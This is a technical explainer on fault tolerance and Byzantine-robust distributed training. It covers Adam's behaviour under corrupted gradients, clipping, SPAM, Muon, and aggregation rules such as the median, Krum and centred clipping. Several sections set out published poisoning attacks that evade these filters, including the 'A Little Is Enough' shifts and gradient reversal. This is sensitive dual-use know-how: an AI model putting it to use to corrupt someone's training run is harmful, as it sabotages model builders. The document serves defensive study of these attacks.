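Altenbernd and colleagues then ran the same faults with and without clipping. They label the affected routine "FP9", with FP for forward pass, but the model has only five forward routines and they are discussing backward-pass faults. They almost certainly mean BP9, the last of the ten backward routines.

Without clipping, a single corrupted gradient stopped the model from learning, although the machines kept working and the run showed no NaN. The square of any gradient entry above about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number and becomes infinite. Adam adds this square to the second moment, which then stays infinite because 0.999 times infinity is infinity. The optimiser divides every later gradient for that parameter by infinity and gets zero. Weight decay still works, since it doesn't depend on the gradient, but with these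 settings it shrinks a parameter by only about 1% per thousand steps.

An entry that is itself infinite instead makes both moments infinite. The update then divides infinity by the square root of infinity, which gives NaN.

With clipping on, training continued, but the loss rose in repeated bumps after the faults. The spike calculation suggests this happened because clipping limited only the overall size of the gradient. Where the corruption was concentrated, some parameters would still have received many times their usual gradient, and momentum would have carried the error through the following steps. Altenbernd and colleagues also saw the update size jump immediately after a fault and the loss rise gradually afterwards.

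Clipping fails when the norm is infinite, which can happen even if every entry is finite, because the squares used to compute the norm can overflow. The scaling factor $\tau/\lVert g\rVert$ is then zero, which sets the entire gradient to zero, and the optimiser updates every parameter from momentum alone. One such step does little harm in the example above, where the parameter moves by 0.90 of a normal step in the direction it was already going. Altenbernd and colleagues leave open whether momentum-only steps are more dangerous where the loss is very sensitive to small changes.

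By default, PyTorch's gradient clipping function doesn't raise an error when the gradient norm is infinite or NaN, as *Source code for torch.nn.utils.clip_grad* shows. It divides the maximum allowed norm by the actual norm plus 10⁻⁶, caps the result at 1 and multiplies every gradient by it. Users can turn on an option that raises an error instead.

A NaN norm does more damage than an infinite one because it makes the scaling factor NaN, and multiplying by that factor makes every gradient entry NaN. In the two-GPU test by Wang and colleagues, which used plain SGD without clipping, one NaN in the gradient made one parameter NaN at the first update. PyTorch's clipping function would have spread that NaN to all 577 parameters in the same update.

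Altenbernd and colleagues argue that data parallelism makes the infinite-norm problem more serious. If one worker sends extremely large values, the norm of the averaged gradient can become infinite. Clipping then discards every worker's contribution to that step, which in a large run could be the work of thousands of machines. They did not test this, but it follows directly from the formula. A worker that sent such values at every step, through malice or a permanent fault, would halt the run. In the one-parameter example, momentum would carry the parameter the equivalent of about nine more normal steps before it stopped moving. With 10,000 workers, a single entry of about 2 × 10²³ from one of them would make the norm infinite, and that value is well within the range of a 32-bit number.

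### Resetting the moments

If a bad gradient does its lasting damage through the moments, erasing them should limit that damage. Huang and colleagues built the optimiser SPAM (Spike-Aware Adam with Momentum Reset) on this idea. They were studying ordinary training rather than faults or attacks, and found many gradient spikes, some of them 1,000 times the typical size, which coincided with small bumps in the loss. When they set the spiking gradient entries to zero while training a 60-million-parameter model, its final perplexity improved.

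SPAM changes Adam in two ways. Every 500 steps, it sets both moments of every parameter to zero, then raises the learning rate gradually over 150 steps. Between resets, it shrinks any gradient entry whose square exceeds 5,000 times that parameter's second moment. The entry keeps its sign but is reduced to $\sqrt{5000}$, or about 71, times its usual size.

In the one-parameter example, the cap doesn't reduce the first jump, since a spike of 71 still gives an immediate step of about 3.3. But it shortens the slowdown, and the parameter is back to half speed after about 510 steps instead of thousands. The gradual restart is necessary because the moments contain only the newest gradient right after a reset. Without bias correction, every parameter would then take a step of 3.2 at once, as if each had just received a huge spike. Huang and colleagues found that performance dropped significantly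 when they left out the restart phase.

They compared the final perplexity of models of four sizes, trained on 1.1 to 11.6 billion tokens. Lower is better.

| Optimiser | 60M | 130M | 350M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 34.09 | 24.91 | 18.77 | 16.13 |
| Adam with norm clipping | 33.33 | 24.88 | 18.51 | 15.22 |
| SPAM | 30.46 | 23.36 | 17.42 | 14.66 |

Adam with norm clipping is the fairer comparison, since most runs already use it. Huang and colleagues' method achieves a loss 0.09 nats lower than that baseline for the smallest model and 0.04 lower for the largest. With the 130-million-parameter model, performance improved as they shortened the interval between resets from 2,500 steps to 500, but worsened at shorter intervals.

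SPAM resets on a schedule, not in response to a spike, so if a poisoned update causes a spike at a random moment, the next reset is 250 steps away on average. By then the first moment has done nearly all its damage, so the reset mainly repairs the second moment. Altenbernd and colleagues describe SPAM somewhat differently, as resetting the parameters whose gradients spike. They consider it an open question whether resets would help against hardware errors, because one error can corrupt gradients throughout the model and so trigger a great many resets.

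Some of SPAM's gain may also be unrelated to spikes. Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Understanding Quantization of Optimizer States in LLM Pre-training*, found that resets help substantially when the software stores the moments in bfloat16 or a less precise format, but often much less in full precision. At low precision, a running average can stop changing because any change smaller than half the gap between neighbouring representable numbers rounds back to the old value. Topollai and Choromanska estimate that with $\beta_2=0.999$, rounding blocks about 95% of updates to a second moment stored in bfloat16. Huang and colleagues used bfloat16 in all their experiments.

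The same rounding could make the damage from a spike permanent. An inflated second moment should shrink by 0.1% per step, but neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.4% to 0.8% apart. With rounding to the nearest number, the stored value would never shrink, and the parameter would keep updating slowly until something reset the moment. A periodic reset would therefore fix the problem, whereas with full-precision moments it would only speed up a recovery that was already happening.

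### Steps of fixed length

Some optimisers control the length of the step directly. Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness*, study a method that divides the combined momentum $v$ by its own length:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\gamma\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Here $v$ is a running average of gradients, like Adam's first moment. Every step has length $\gamma$, whether $v$ is tiny or enormous.

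Muon applies the same principle to the weight matrices that hold most of a network's parameters. A matrix stretches some directions more than others, and its singular values measure how much. Muon keeps the directions of the momentum matrix but sets all its singular values to 1, then multiplies the result by the learning rate. Malinovsky and colleagues describe this as a trust-region step, in which the optimiser minimises a linear approximation of the loss within a fixed distance $\eta$ of the current parameters.

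How an optimiser treats singular values matters because some corruption affects only a few of them. In *Gradient Clipping Beyond Vector Norms*, Yukhimchuk, Kolar and colleagues (2026) replaced a few well-predicted tokens in a GPT-2 batch with very improbable ones. The largest singular values of the gradient matrices rose sharply, while the others stayed largely the same. The paper proposes spectral clipping, which caps each singular value separately.

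Suppose corruption turns singular values of 1, 1, 1 and 1 into 1,000, 1, 1 and 1. Clipping by norm with a limit of 1 gives about 1, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.001, so the uncorrupted part nearly disappears. Spectral clipping with the same limit gives 1, 1, 1 and 1. An exact Muon step would also give four ones, which confines the corruption to one direction in four. In practice, Muon approximates this step with typically five rounds of matrix multiplication, which can magnify small singular values only by a limited amount, so a large enough spike would still be much larger than the other values.

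Using a fixed step length doesn't erase the momentum either. Suppose the parameter with a steady gradient of 1 instead moves one fixed step at a time in the direction of a running average with a decay rate of 0.9. A single gradient of −1,000 then keeps the average negative for 44 steps, and the parameter moves backwards at full speed throughout. A gradient of −1,000,000 sends it backwards for 110 steps. Adam would move backwards a total distance of about 32 normal steps in both cases, because its inflated second moment also shrinks the bad steps. Once the average turns positive, the fixed-length method immediately returns to full speed in the right direction, whereas Adam would take thousands of steps to do so.

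Bolatov and colleagues derive a condition for when a fixed-length step reduces the loss. If $\nabla f$ is the true gradient of the loss $f$, then one step changes the loss by at most

$$-\gamma\lVert\nabla f\rVert+2\gamma\lVert v-\nabla f\rVert$$

plus a term that becomes negligible when $\gamma$ is small. The formula guarantees progress only while the error in $v$ is less than half as long as the true gradient. If a worker keeps the combined momentum pointing the wrong way, the model moves steadily uphill in steps of perfectly normal length. Both Bolatov and colleagues and Malinovsky and colleagues therefore replace the plain average with robust aggregation, a rule for combining contributions that a minority of workers can't move arbitrarily far. Malinovsky and colleagues also compared two ways of combining the workers' messages under an attack of limited size, keeping the honest workers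 fixed. A robust rule, an approximate geometric median, did substantially better than the average.

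## Why can training still fail to converge when outliers are filtered out?

If a server combines gradients by taking their median instead of their average, the result stays within the range of the honest values even when one worker sends an arbitrarily large number. Training can still miss the optimum because honest gradients differ from one another, so attackers can push the result towards the edge of that range at every step.

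### Three rules on five gradients

Take a model with two parameters and five workers, of which A to D are honest and E is Byzantine.

| Worker | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 3 |
| E | −90 | 100 |

The server would like to have the average of the four honest vectors, (2.25, 3), but it doesn't know which four are honest.

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each entry separately. The first entries, sorted, are −90, 1, 2, 2 and 4, so the middle one is 2.

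The trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values of each entry and averages the rest. It drops one value from each end for every Byzantine worker the server wants to tolerate, which here is one. For the first entry, it drops −90 and 4 and averages 1, 2 and 2.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017, picks one worker's whole vector. With $n$ workers, of which $f$ may be Byzantine, it scores each vector by summing the squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, then outputs the one with the lowest score. Here each score is the sum of two squared distances. A scores 4, B and C score 6, D scores 10 and E scores more than 35,000, so Krum outputs A's vector.

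| Rule | Result | Distance from the honest average |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (−16.2, 22.4) | 26.8 |
| Median | (2, 3) | 0.25 |
| Trimmed mean | (1.67, 3.33) | 0.67 |
| Krum | (1, 3) | 1.25 |

All three robust rules remove nearly all of E's influence, but none recovers the honest average. The trimmed mean is too low in the first entry because the rule drops an honest 4 along with the −90. E could have produced the same three results by sending (0, 5), which is just outside the honest range.

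These rules need an honest majority. If three of the five workers sent (−90, 100), that would be the median, and Krum would pick it too. No other rule can avoid this requirement, because attackers who make up half the workers can follow the protocol perfectly on their own data, and there is then no way to tell from the messages which half is honest. The rules also need messages that can be compared with each other, so they don't apply to activations that pass along a single pipeline.

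### The error that remains

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, define a robust rule by how close it comes to the honest average. Let $\delta$ be the fraction of Byzantine workers, and let $\rho^2$ be a bound on the expected squared distance between any two honest vectors. If $\bar x$ is the honest average and $\hat x$ is the rule's output, the definition requires

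$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat x-\bar x\rVert^2\le c\,\delta\,\rho^2,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the expected value and $c$ is a constant that depends on the rule. The error must vanish when there are no attackers, or when all the honest vectors are identical. In between, it may grow with the spread of the honest vectors. If each honest gradient is the true gradient plus independent noise of typical length $\sigma$, then $\rho^2=2\sigma^2$, and the permitted error is of order $\sigma\sqrt\delta$.

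Karimireddy and colleagues also give a lower bound of the same order that applies to any rule. An example with a single parameter shows why. Suppose that 10% of the workers are attackers who send 3.16, while the honest workers all send 0, which is the true gradient. Now suppose that there are no attackers, but the data are skewed so that an honest gradient is 3.16 with probability 10% and 0 otherwise. The true gradient is then 0.316, and the standard deviation of the honest gradients is just under 1. The server receives roughly the same mixture of messages in both situations, so its output will be wrong by at least 0.158 in one of them. In general, the two true gradients differ by $\sigma\sqrt\delta$.

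Adding workers doesn't reduce the bias attackers can introduce if the fraction of attackers stays the same. Averaging 1,000 honest gradients reduces the random noise to about $0.03\sigma$, but the possible bias with 10% attackers is still about $0.3\sigma$. Attackers can also push in the same direction at every step, so their bias doesn't cancel over time as random noise largely does.

On a quadratic loss $hx^2/2$, with curvature $h$, the honest gradient $hx$ grows with distance from the minimum until it balances the bias. Training then stops at

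$$|x|=\frac{\sigma\sqrt\delta}{h},\qquad\text{where the excess loss is}\qquad \frac{\delta\sigma^2}{2h}.$$

With 10% attackers, $\sigma=1$ and curvature $h=1$, the excess loss is 0.05. With a curvature of 0.01 it is 5, because the same bias moves the parameter much farther where the loss is flatter. Lowering the learning rate slows the drift but doesn't change where it ends.

Many well-known rules don't meet the definition. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the median, the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors) and Krum can miss the optimum even when every worker is honest. Suppose each gradient is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The average tends to zero as the number of workers grows, but the median of an odd number of gradients is always +1 or −1. The same paper describes a skewed distribution with mean 1.5, where the median is about 1.26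 however many workers there are. Language data often produce gradients with rare, very large values, so this failure is relevant to language models.

Karimireddy and colleagues demonstrated this failure on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. They made each digit half as common as the one before, split the shuffled images among 16 honest workers and had each worker compute its gradient from one image at a time. Rules based on the median and geometric median reached only 75% accuracy, which is the share of images showing the two most common digits. These rules had discarded the gradients for the other eight digits as outliers.

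### One entry among a million

The early attacks on robust aggregation, from 2018 to 2020, used small image classifiers. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) attacked rules that judge a gradient by its overall distance from the others. This distance can be the same for a small difference in every entry as for a huge difference in one.

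The available room is easy to work out. Let each of $d$ entries have independent noise with standard deviation $s$. Two honest gradients then differ by a squared distance of about $2ds^2$. An attacker who sends the honest average in every entry is closer than that, at about $ds^2$ from each honest gradient. It can spend the remaining $ds^2$ on a single entry, which lets it move that entry by

$$s\sqrt d$$

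while staying as close to the honest workers as they are to each other. With a million parameters, that is 1,000 times the normal noise in the entry. El Mhamdi and colleagues note that, as with plain averaging, an estimate of the honest average is enough for the attack.

A large change to one parameter can move the model into a region that normal training rarely reaches. El Mhamdi and colleagues report that a single Byzantine worker can make training under the existing aggregation rules converge to useless models, and that the damage in their experiments depended on the learning rate. They don't dispute the earlier convergence proofs, but for a neural network those proofs guarantee only that training reaches a point where the gradient is close to zero, and the loss there may be very high.

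The proposed remedy, Bulyan, combines the two ways of filtering. It runs Krum repeatedly to select $n-2f$ gradients, then, for each entry, averages the selected values closest to the median, so a single extreme entry no longer gets through. However, Bulyan needs at least $4f+3$ workers, which means honest workers must outnumber Byzantine ones by more than three to one. The next attack got past Bulyan's filter by changing every entry slightly.

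### A shift inside the noise

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack in which the corrupted workers all send the same vector. For each parameter, they estimate the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the honest workers' values and send $\mu+z\sigma$, with $z$ as large as possible without the filter removing the value.

The paper's example has 50 workers, 24 of them corrupted. A majority is 26, so the attackers need two honest workers whose values lie farther out than theirs. The attackers' value is then the median. Since 48 of the 50 workers, or 96%, should be no farther out than the attackers' value, the paper uses the $z$ that 96% of a normal distribution falls below, which is $z=1.75$.

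That calculation seems slightly off, because only 26 of the workers are honest, and 4% of them, or about one on average, would lie beyond $1.75\sigma$. A reviewer on the NeurIPS review page for *A Little Is Enough* (2019) writes the condition using only the honest workers, which gives 24/26, or 92.3%, and $z\approx1.43$. The difference matters little for the median, because when too few honest values lie beyond the attackers', the median is one of the highest honest values, which are also typically 1.5 to 2 standard deviations above the mean.

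Baruch and colleagues tested whether shifts of this size cause harm on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their MNIST network had almost 80,000 parameters and their CIFAR-10 network about a million. Each of the 51 workers did some local training and then sent its whole parameter vector. The researchers applied no filter, shifted every worker's values in every round, and recorded the best accuracy.

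| Shift in standard deviations | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.1% | 59.6% |
| 0.5 | 89.0% | 28.4% |
| 1 | 82.4% | 20.9% |
| 1.5 | 77.8% | 17.5% |

Random guessing would get 10% accuracy. The same shift does more harm on CIFAR-10, probably because the workers' updates vary more on the harder task, so a standard deviation is larger.

Baruch and colleagues then compared the rules on CIFAR-10, with only 20% of the workers corrupted and a shift of one standard deviation. The percentage drops in accuracy they report must be relative to the clean accuracy of 59.6%, since a drop of 66 percentage points for Krum would take accuracy below zero.

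| Rule | Relative drop | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

Krum's 20% accuracy is almost the same as when every worker's vector was shifted by one standard deviation. This fits the explanation that Krum kept choosing the attackers' vector, which lies close to the centre in every entry, over honest vectors with ordinary noise. Bulyan is vulnerable for a similar reason. With 51 workers, 12 of them attackers, its selection stage keeps 27 vectors. If all 12 attackers' vectors are selected, they make up 44% of the values the second stage receives.

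Plain averaging did best because it diluted the shift, but it isn't a usable defence because one huge message defeats it. An attacker who doesn't know which rule the server uses could have one worker send huge values and the rest send shifts small enough to pass as normal noise.

In the published version, Baruch and colleagues claim to halve accuracy by corrupting fewer than 25% of workers, and they extend the claim to CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They also say that attackers can estimate the mean and standard deviation from the corrupted workers' data alone. One reviewer objected that it was unclear from the experiments whether the attackers were limited to that information. Another thought three models on small datasets were too little evidence to validate an attack.

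### Pointing the median and Krum uphill

Xie and colleagues attacked the direction of the combined gradient. Their Byzantine workers send $-\epsilon g$, where $g$ is the true gradient and $\epsilon$ is a positive number. The best $\epsilon$ for the attacker depends on the aggregation rule.

To defeat the median, attackers should send large values with the opposite sign to the true gradient. With 25 workers, 12 of them attackers, the median is the 13th value from the bottom. If the true gradient is positive in some entry and every attacker sends a value below all the honest ones, the median is the lowest of the 13 honest values. Xie and colleagues prove that its expected value is negative whenever the true gradient is smaller than $\sigma/\sqrt{12}$, or $0.29\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is now the standard deviation of the noise in that entry. Their proof covers noise of any shape. For bell-shaped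 noise, the lowest of 13 values is on average $1.67\sigma$ below the mean, so the attack reverses much larger gradients than the theorem guarantees.

Against Krum, $\epsilon$ should be small, so that the reversed gradient stays close to the honest ones. With 25 workers and 11 attackers, each gradient's score is the sum of 12 squared distances. The attackers send identical vectors, so 10 of an attacker's 12 distances are zero. An honest gradient has no identical copies, so its score is usually higher, and Krum then selects the attackers' short vector, which points the wrong way.

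Xie and colleagues tested an attack on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers. They trained normally for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, then corrupted 12 workers when testing the median and 11 when testing Krum. These are the most corrupted workers each rule is supposed to tolerate, so this was the hardest case for the defence. They report that the attack broke training under both rules.

Filtering rules can fail despite their proofs of convergence because the proofs assume that the noise in honest workers' gradients is small compared with the true gradient. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2020) give the conditions in *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning*. For 51 workers, 12 of them attackers, their formulas require the typical length of the noise to be below about 16% of the length of the true gradient for the median, and below about 4% for Krum.

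A reviewer of the Baruch paper asked whether it showed anything more than that defences fail when their assumptions don't hold. El-Mhamdi and colleagues showed how often training violates those assumptions. In 394 of their 400 runs under attack, Krum's condition never held. In the other six, neither condition held for more than 4 of the 3,000 steps.

Hardware faults rarely look like these attacks. A flipped exponent bit tends to produce an extreme value that a median removes, and small random errors mostly cancel over time. A small error keeps pointing in a harmful direction for thousands of steps only if someone intends it or a persistent fault happens to produce it.

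### Rules without memory

The median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan use only the updates from the current step. If the same five workers out of 50 send the highest values a thousand times in a row, these rules cannot detect the pattern, because each batch looks ordinary on its own. Relabelling the workers at random before each step would not change the rules' output.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that this forgetfulness has a price. For any rule that ignores the workers' identities, there is a simple bowl-shaped loss on which attackers keep the expected error at or above the order of

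$$\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{h},$$

however long training runs, provided that there are enough workers. This has the same form as the excess loss on the quadratic, where a constant bias balanced the honest gradient. They sometimes describe this failure to converge as divergence. Malinovsky and colleagues add the caution that the theorem doesn't make memoryless rules fail on every problem.

The proof also explains how memory could help. In the example with 3.16 and 0, skewed data would produce the high values at different workers in different steps, while attackers who want a constant bias must keep producing them at the same workers. A server that tracks each worker over time can therefore tell skewed data from an attack. If a different set of workers is Byzantine at each step, tracking doesn't help and the limit applies to every rule.

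### Averaging over time before combining

Both groups, Karimireddy and colleagues and El-Mhamdi and colleagues, arrived at the same remedy. Each worker keeps a running average of its own gradients and sends that to the server, which then applies a robust rule. In the version by Karimireddy and colleagues, worker $i$ sends

$$m_i\leftarrow\beta m_i+(1-\beta)\,g_i,$$

which has the same form as Adam's first moment. A Byzantine worker can still send anything, but it now has to hide among averages.

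If a worker's noise is independent from step to step, the running average of its gradients has $(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)$ times the variance of a single gradient. The table shows how this changes the room attackers have to hide in. The last column gives the excess loss from the earlier formula, with 10% attackers and $\sigma=h=1$.

| $\beta$ | Noise in an honest message | A shift of 1.5 standard deviations | Excess loss |
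|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $\sigma$ | $1.5\sigma$ | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | $0.23\sigma$ | $0.34\sigma$ | 0.0026 |
| 0.99 | $0.07\sigma$ | $0.11\sigma$ | 0.00025 |

Each worker has to average its gradients over steps before the robust rule combines them. The order matters for a median, though not for a plain average. If the median is $1.5\sigma$ too high at every step, its running average is also $1.5\sigma$ too high. Momentum in an ordinary optimiser can't remove this error because it acts only on the combined gradient.

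A long average contains gradients from older parameters, so the model must move slowly enough for them to remain useful. In the analysis by Karimireddy and colleagues, the learning rate and $1-\beta$ shrink together as the planned run gets longer. The hiding room then shrinks towards zero, and after $T$ steps the average squared length of the gradient is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac1n+\delta\right)}.$$

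If 10% of the workers are attackers, the bracket can't go below 0.1, its value in a clean run with ten workers. By this estimate, which ignores constants, training with thousands of workers would still converge, but no faster than with ten clean ones.

Karimireddy and colleagues paired this with a new rule, centred clipping, which also uses memory. The server starts from the previous step's combined vector $v$ and calculates each worker's difference from it. It shortens any difference longer than $\tau$ to length $\tau$, then adds the average of all the differences to $v$. In the five-worker example with $v=(2,3)$ and $\tau=3$, the rule cuts E's difference from 134 to 3 and leaves the honest workers' differences unchanged. The result is (1.79, 3.44), which is 0.64 from the honest average.

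In their tests, they trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers. Five workers were Byzantine in most attacks, and 11 were Byzantine in the attack by Xie and colleagues. Momentum generally improved every rule, and centred clipping with momentum performed almost as well as training without attackers. El-Mhamdi and colleagues trained 440 models with three robust rules and found that the accuracy lost to attackers fell elevenfold when the workers computed the momentum.

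The guarantees for centred clipping are weaker than these results. The proof covers at most 10% Byzantine workers, with an error constant $c$ of 4,000. Malinovsky and colleagues also object that the analysis needs $\tau$ to match the spread of the honest workers' updates, a value unavailable to the server. In the CIFAR-10 tests, however, accuracy remained good with values of $\tau$ from 0.1 to 1,000.

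### When honest workers have different data

All of this assumes that honest workers draw from the same data, so their gradients differ only by chance. If one worker has French text and another has source code, averaging their gradients over time does not remove the difference between them.

Suppose each of ten workers has a loss $(x-a)^2/2$, where $a$ is the value that best fits its own data. Seven workers have $a=0$ and three have $a=10$. If all ten are honest, the best shared value of $x$ is 3. If the three are attackers with made-up data, the best value for the honest workers is 0. Each worker sends the same messages at every step in both cases, so remembering past messages doesn't help tell the cases apart. Any final value of $x$ will therefore be at least 1.5 away from the best value in at least one of them.

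This leaves a floor under the error that no rule can remove without outside information, such as a trusted check of each worker's data. Bolatov and colleagues calculate a bound for their fixed-length-step method. After $K$ steps, the smallest expected length of the gradient is at most of order $K^{-1/4}$ plus

$$4\kappa\zeta.$$

Here $\zeta$ measures how far the honest workers' true gradients are from their average, and $\kappa$ measures how much of that spread becomes error in the aggregation rule's output. More steps shrink the other terms, but slowly, because a tenfold improvement takes 10,000 times as many steps. The floor is zero only when the honest workers' true gradients agree or the rule makes no error.

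Nearest-neighbour mixing brings honest messages closer together by replacing each message with an average of the messages closest to it before the server applies the robust rule. The server still can't tell whether a minority with unusual data is honest. A company that controls all its machines can do better by shuffling the data among them, but this may not be possible when machines belong to strangers or hold private data.

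### Robust training in 2026

Bolatov and colleagues combined worker momentum, a robust aggregation rule and fixed-length steps to handle losses whose curvature grows with the gradient, where an ordinary step can be far too long. They trained a network of about 109,000 parameters on MNIST for 1,500 steps, using 20 workers, three of which were Byzantine.

Bolatov and colleagues sorted the images by digit before dividing them, so each digit was on about two workers. This is a severe test because a rule that rejects two unusual workers may reject everything the model could learn about one digit. The attackers reversed their gradients, trained on wrong labels, used the Baruch attack with $z=1$, or behaved honestly for 50 steps and then sent −2 times the honest average. Bolatov and colleagues also trained a small GPT that predicts text one character at a time, and report that their method was more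 robust than momentum methods without the fixed step length.

In the robust version of Muon by Malinovsky and colleagues, each worker sends its momentum, and the server combines the momenta with a robust rule before taking the usual Muon step. Their convergence guarantee also has an error floor that depends on how much the workers' data differ.

They tested the method in simulated federated training, with two image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and a 38-million-parameter language model on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories. The classifiers were ResNet-18, which usually has about 11 million parameters, and the smaller ViT-Tiny. They used five kinds of attack on CIFAR-10 training and four on TinyStories training, with five random seeds for each comparison. Under attack, Muon reached higher accuracy on images and lower perplexity on text than SGD or SGD with fixed-length steps. In a separate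 comparison with fixed honest workers, it also had lower perplexity on unseen stories than tuned AdamW. These comparisons are between particular configurations, so they don't show that Muon is more robust in general.

Large open models have hundreds of billions of parameters, about 10,000 times as many as the TinyStories model, and companies train them on thousands of GPUs for far more than 1,500 steps. None of these papers tests robust aggregation near that scale. Larger batches would reduce the noise in honest updates, leaving less room to hide poisoned ones, but more parameters would increase that room under any aggregation rule based on overall distance.

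Computation and communication are also problems at that size. Krum computes the distance between every pair of workers' updates, which for 1,000 workers means 499,500 distances at every step, each over all the parameters. The computation for the median and centred clipping grows only in proportion to the number of workers, but both still need each worker's separate message, which a standard all-reduce doesn't provide.

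## When does one poisoned interval derail the whole model?

On a quadratic loss with a stable learning rate, a poisoned interval can delay training but can't derail it. With the loss $hx^2/2$, where $h$ is the curvature, each honest step of plain gradient descent multiplies the parameter $x$ by $1-\eta h$. If the poisoned interval leaves $x$ at a distance $D_0$ from the minimum, the number of honest steps that bring it back to within $D_1$ is

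$$t=\frac{\ln(D_0/D_1)}{-\ln|1-\eta h|},$$

or roughly $\ln(D_0/D_1)/(\eta h)$ when $\eta h$ is small. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, each factor of ten takes 22 steps, so the workers can undo a trillionfold displacement in about 260. With a curvature of 0.01, each factor of ten takes 2,300 steps.

The argument relies on constant curvature and a single minimum, which neural network losses don't have. A poisoned interval can do lasting damage by moving the model to a region where the loss is too sharply curved for the learning rate, slopes towards a worse minimum, or is nearly flat. It can also corrupt the optimiser's running averages or make parameters non-finite.

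### Landing where the loss is too sharp

Once $\eta h$ passes 2, plain gradient descent overshoots by more at every step, as it did when an attacker made the average too long. In a network, the direction with the largest curvature reaches this limit first, and that curvature is called the sharpness. If a poisoned interval moves the model from a region with sharpness $1/\eta$ to one with sharpness $3/\eta$, honest gradients will at first make the overshoot grow.

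Adam has a different limit because it divides each parameter's gradient by roughly $\sqrt v$, the square root of the second moment. This rescales the curvature too. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, worked out the limit by treating the second moment as fixed over short periods. Adam is then unstable when the largest rescaled curvature exceeds

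$$\frac{2+2\beta_1}{(1-\beta_1)\,\eta},$$

which is $38/\eta$ for the usual $\beta_1=0.9$. The limit without momentum is $2/\eta$, so momentum raises it 19-fold. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) suggests that this is one reason why Adam is such a forgiving optimiser.

Healthy training can run at the limit. When Cohen and colleagues trained image classifiers with the gradient of the whole dataset at every step, the rescaled sharpness rose until it reached the limit and then hovered there. They saw similar behaviour with ordinary batches, especially large ones. A quadratic would diverge if its curvature rose above the limit, but these networks kept learning, and Cohen and colleagues say the reason is still unclear.

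### Why some spikes subside

Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, found a mechanism that explains at least some of these recoveries. They studied a small network that multiplies two lists of $n$ weights together and should output zero. If $f$ is its output and $\lambda$ its curvature, each step of gradient descent gives exactly

$$f\leftarrow\Big(1-\eta\lambda+\frac{\eta^2f^2}{n}\Big)f,\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\frac{\eta f^2}{n}\,(\eta\lambda-4).$$

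When $\eta\lambda$ is between 2 and 4, the output grows at first. But the last bracket is negative, so a growing output lowers the curvature. Once the curvature is below $2/\eta$, the loss falls again and the network settles in a flatter region than where it started. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the catapult effect. The table shows the values the two equations give for $n=1{,}000$, $\eta=1$, a starting output of 1 and a starting curvature of 3.

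| Step | Loss | Curvature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 8 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 114 | 2.92 |
| 6 | 336 | 1.80 |
| 7 | 5.4 | 0.32 |
| 11 | 0.42 | 0.25 |

The loss rises almost 700-fold in six steps but is back below its starting value after eleven. If the starting curvature is above 4, the bracket is positive, so the curvature grows along with the output and the run diverges.

So whether a spike subsides depends partly on how far past the limit the poisoned interval takes the model. If the model is only slightly past it, honest training produces a spike and then recovers by itself, but if the model is far past it, honest training diverges. The upper limit of $4/\lambda$ on the learning rate is specific to this small model. Lewkowycz and colleagues found an upper limit of about $12/\lambda$ in experiments on deeper networks with ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. They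 used plain SGD and a squared-error loss and looked at the start of training, so their limits are only a rough guide for a language model disturbed by a fault halfway through an AdamW run.

*Gradient Descent with Polyak's Momentum Finds Flatter Minima via Large Catapults* (2023) describes training near the limit as a repeating cycle. The sharpness gradually rises past the limit, then a catapult brings it down while the loss spikes. The paper also reports that the sharpness drops much more steeply when training combines momentum with learning-rate warm-up, a gradual increase in the learning rate at the start of a run. This cycle can occur without poisoned updates, so a loss spike that subsides is weak evidence of a fault.

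Past the stability limit, gradient clipping can keep the run from diverging, but the run still fails to converge in the affected direction. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, the clipping threshold is 1 and the curvature is 30, so that $\eta h=3$. Without clipping, the distance from the minimum doubles at every step. With clipping, no step is longer than 0.1, and the parameter can bounce back and forth across the minimum, for example between 0.05 and −0.05. Clipping also slows progress in the other directions, because it shrinks the whole gradient. In this example, they progress at two-thirds of their normal speed, and with a curvature of 200 they would progress at a tenth of it.

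### Landing in a worse basin

A basin is the region from which gradient descent leads to one particular minimum. The loss

$$L(x)=\frac{x^4}{4}-\frac{4x^3}{3}+\frac{3x^2}{2}+\frac94$$

has a good minimum at $x=3$, where the loss is zero, and a bad one at $x=0$, where it is 2.25. The ridge between them is at $x=1$. If a poisoned interval pushes a model at the good minimum to 1.1, honest training brings it back. If the push takes it to 0.9, honest training carries it to the bad minimum, where it stays. No spike or strange gradient need follow, because the optimiser is working properly.

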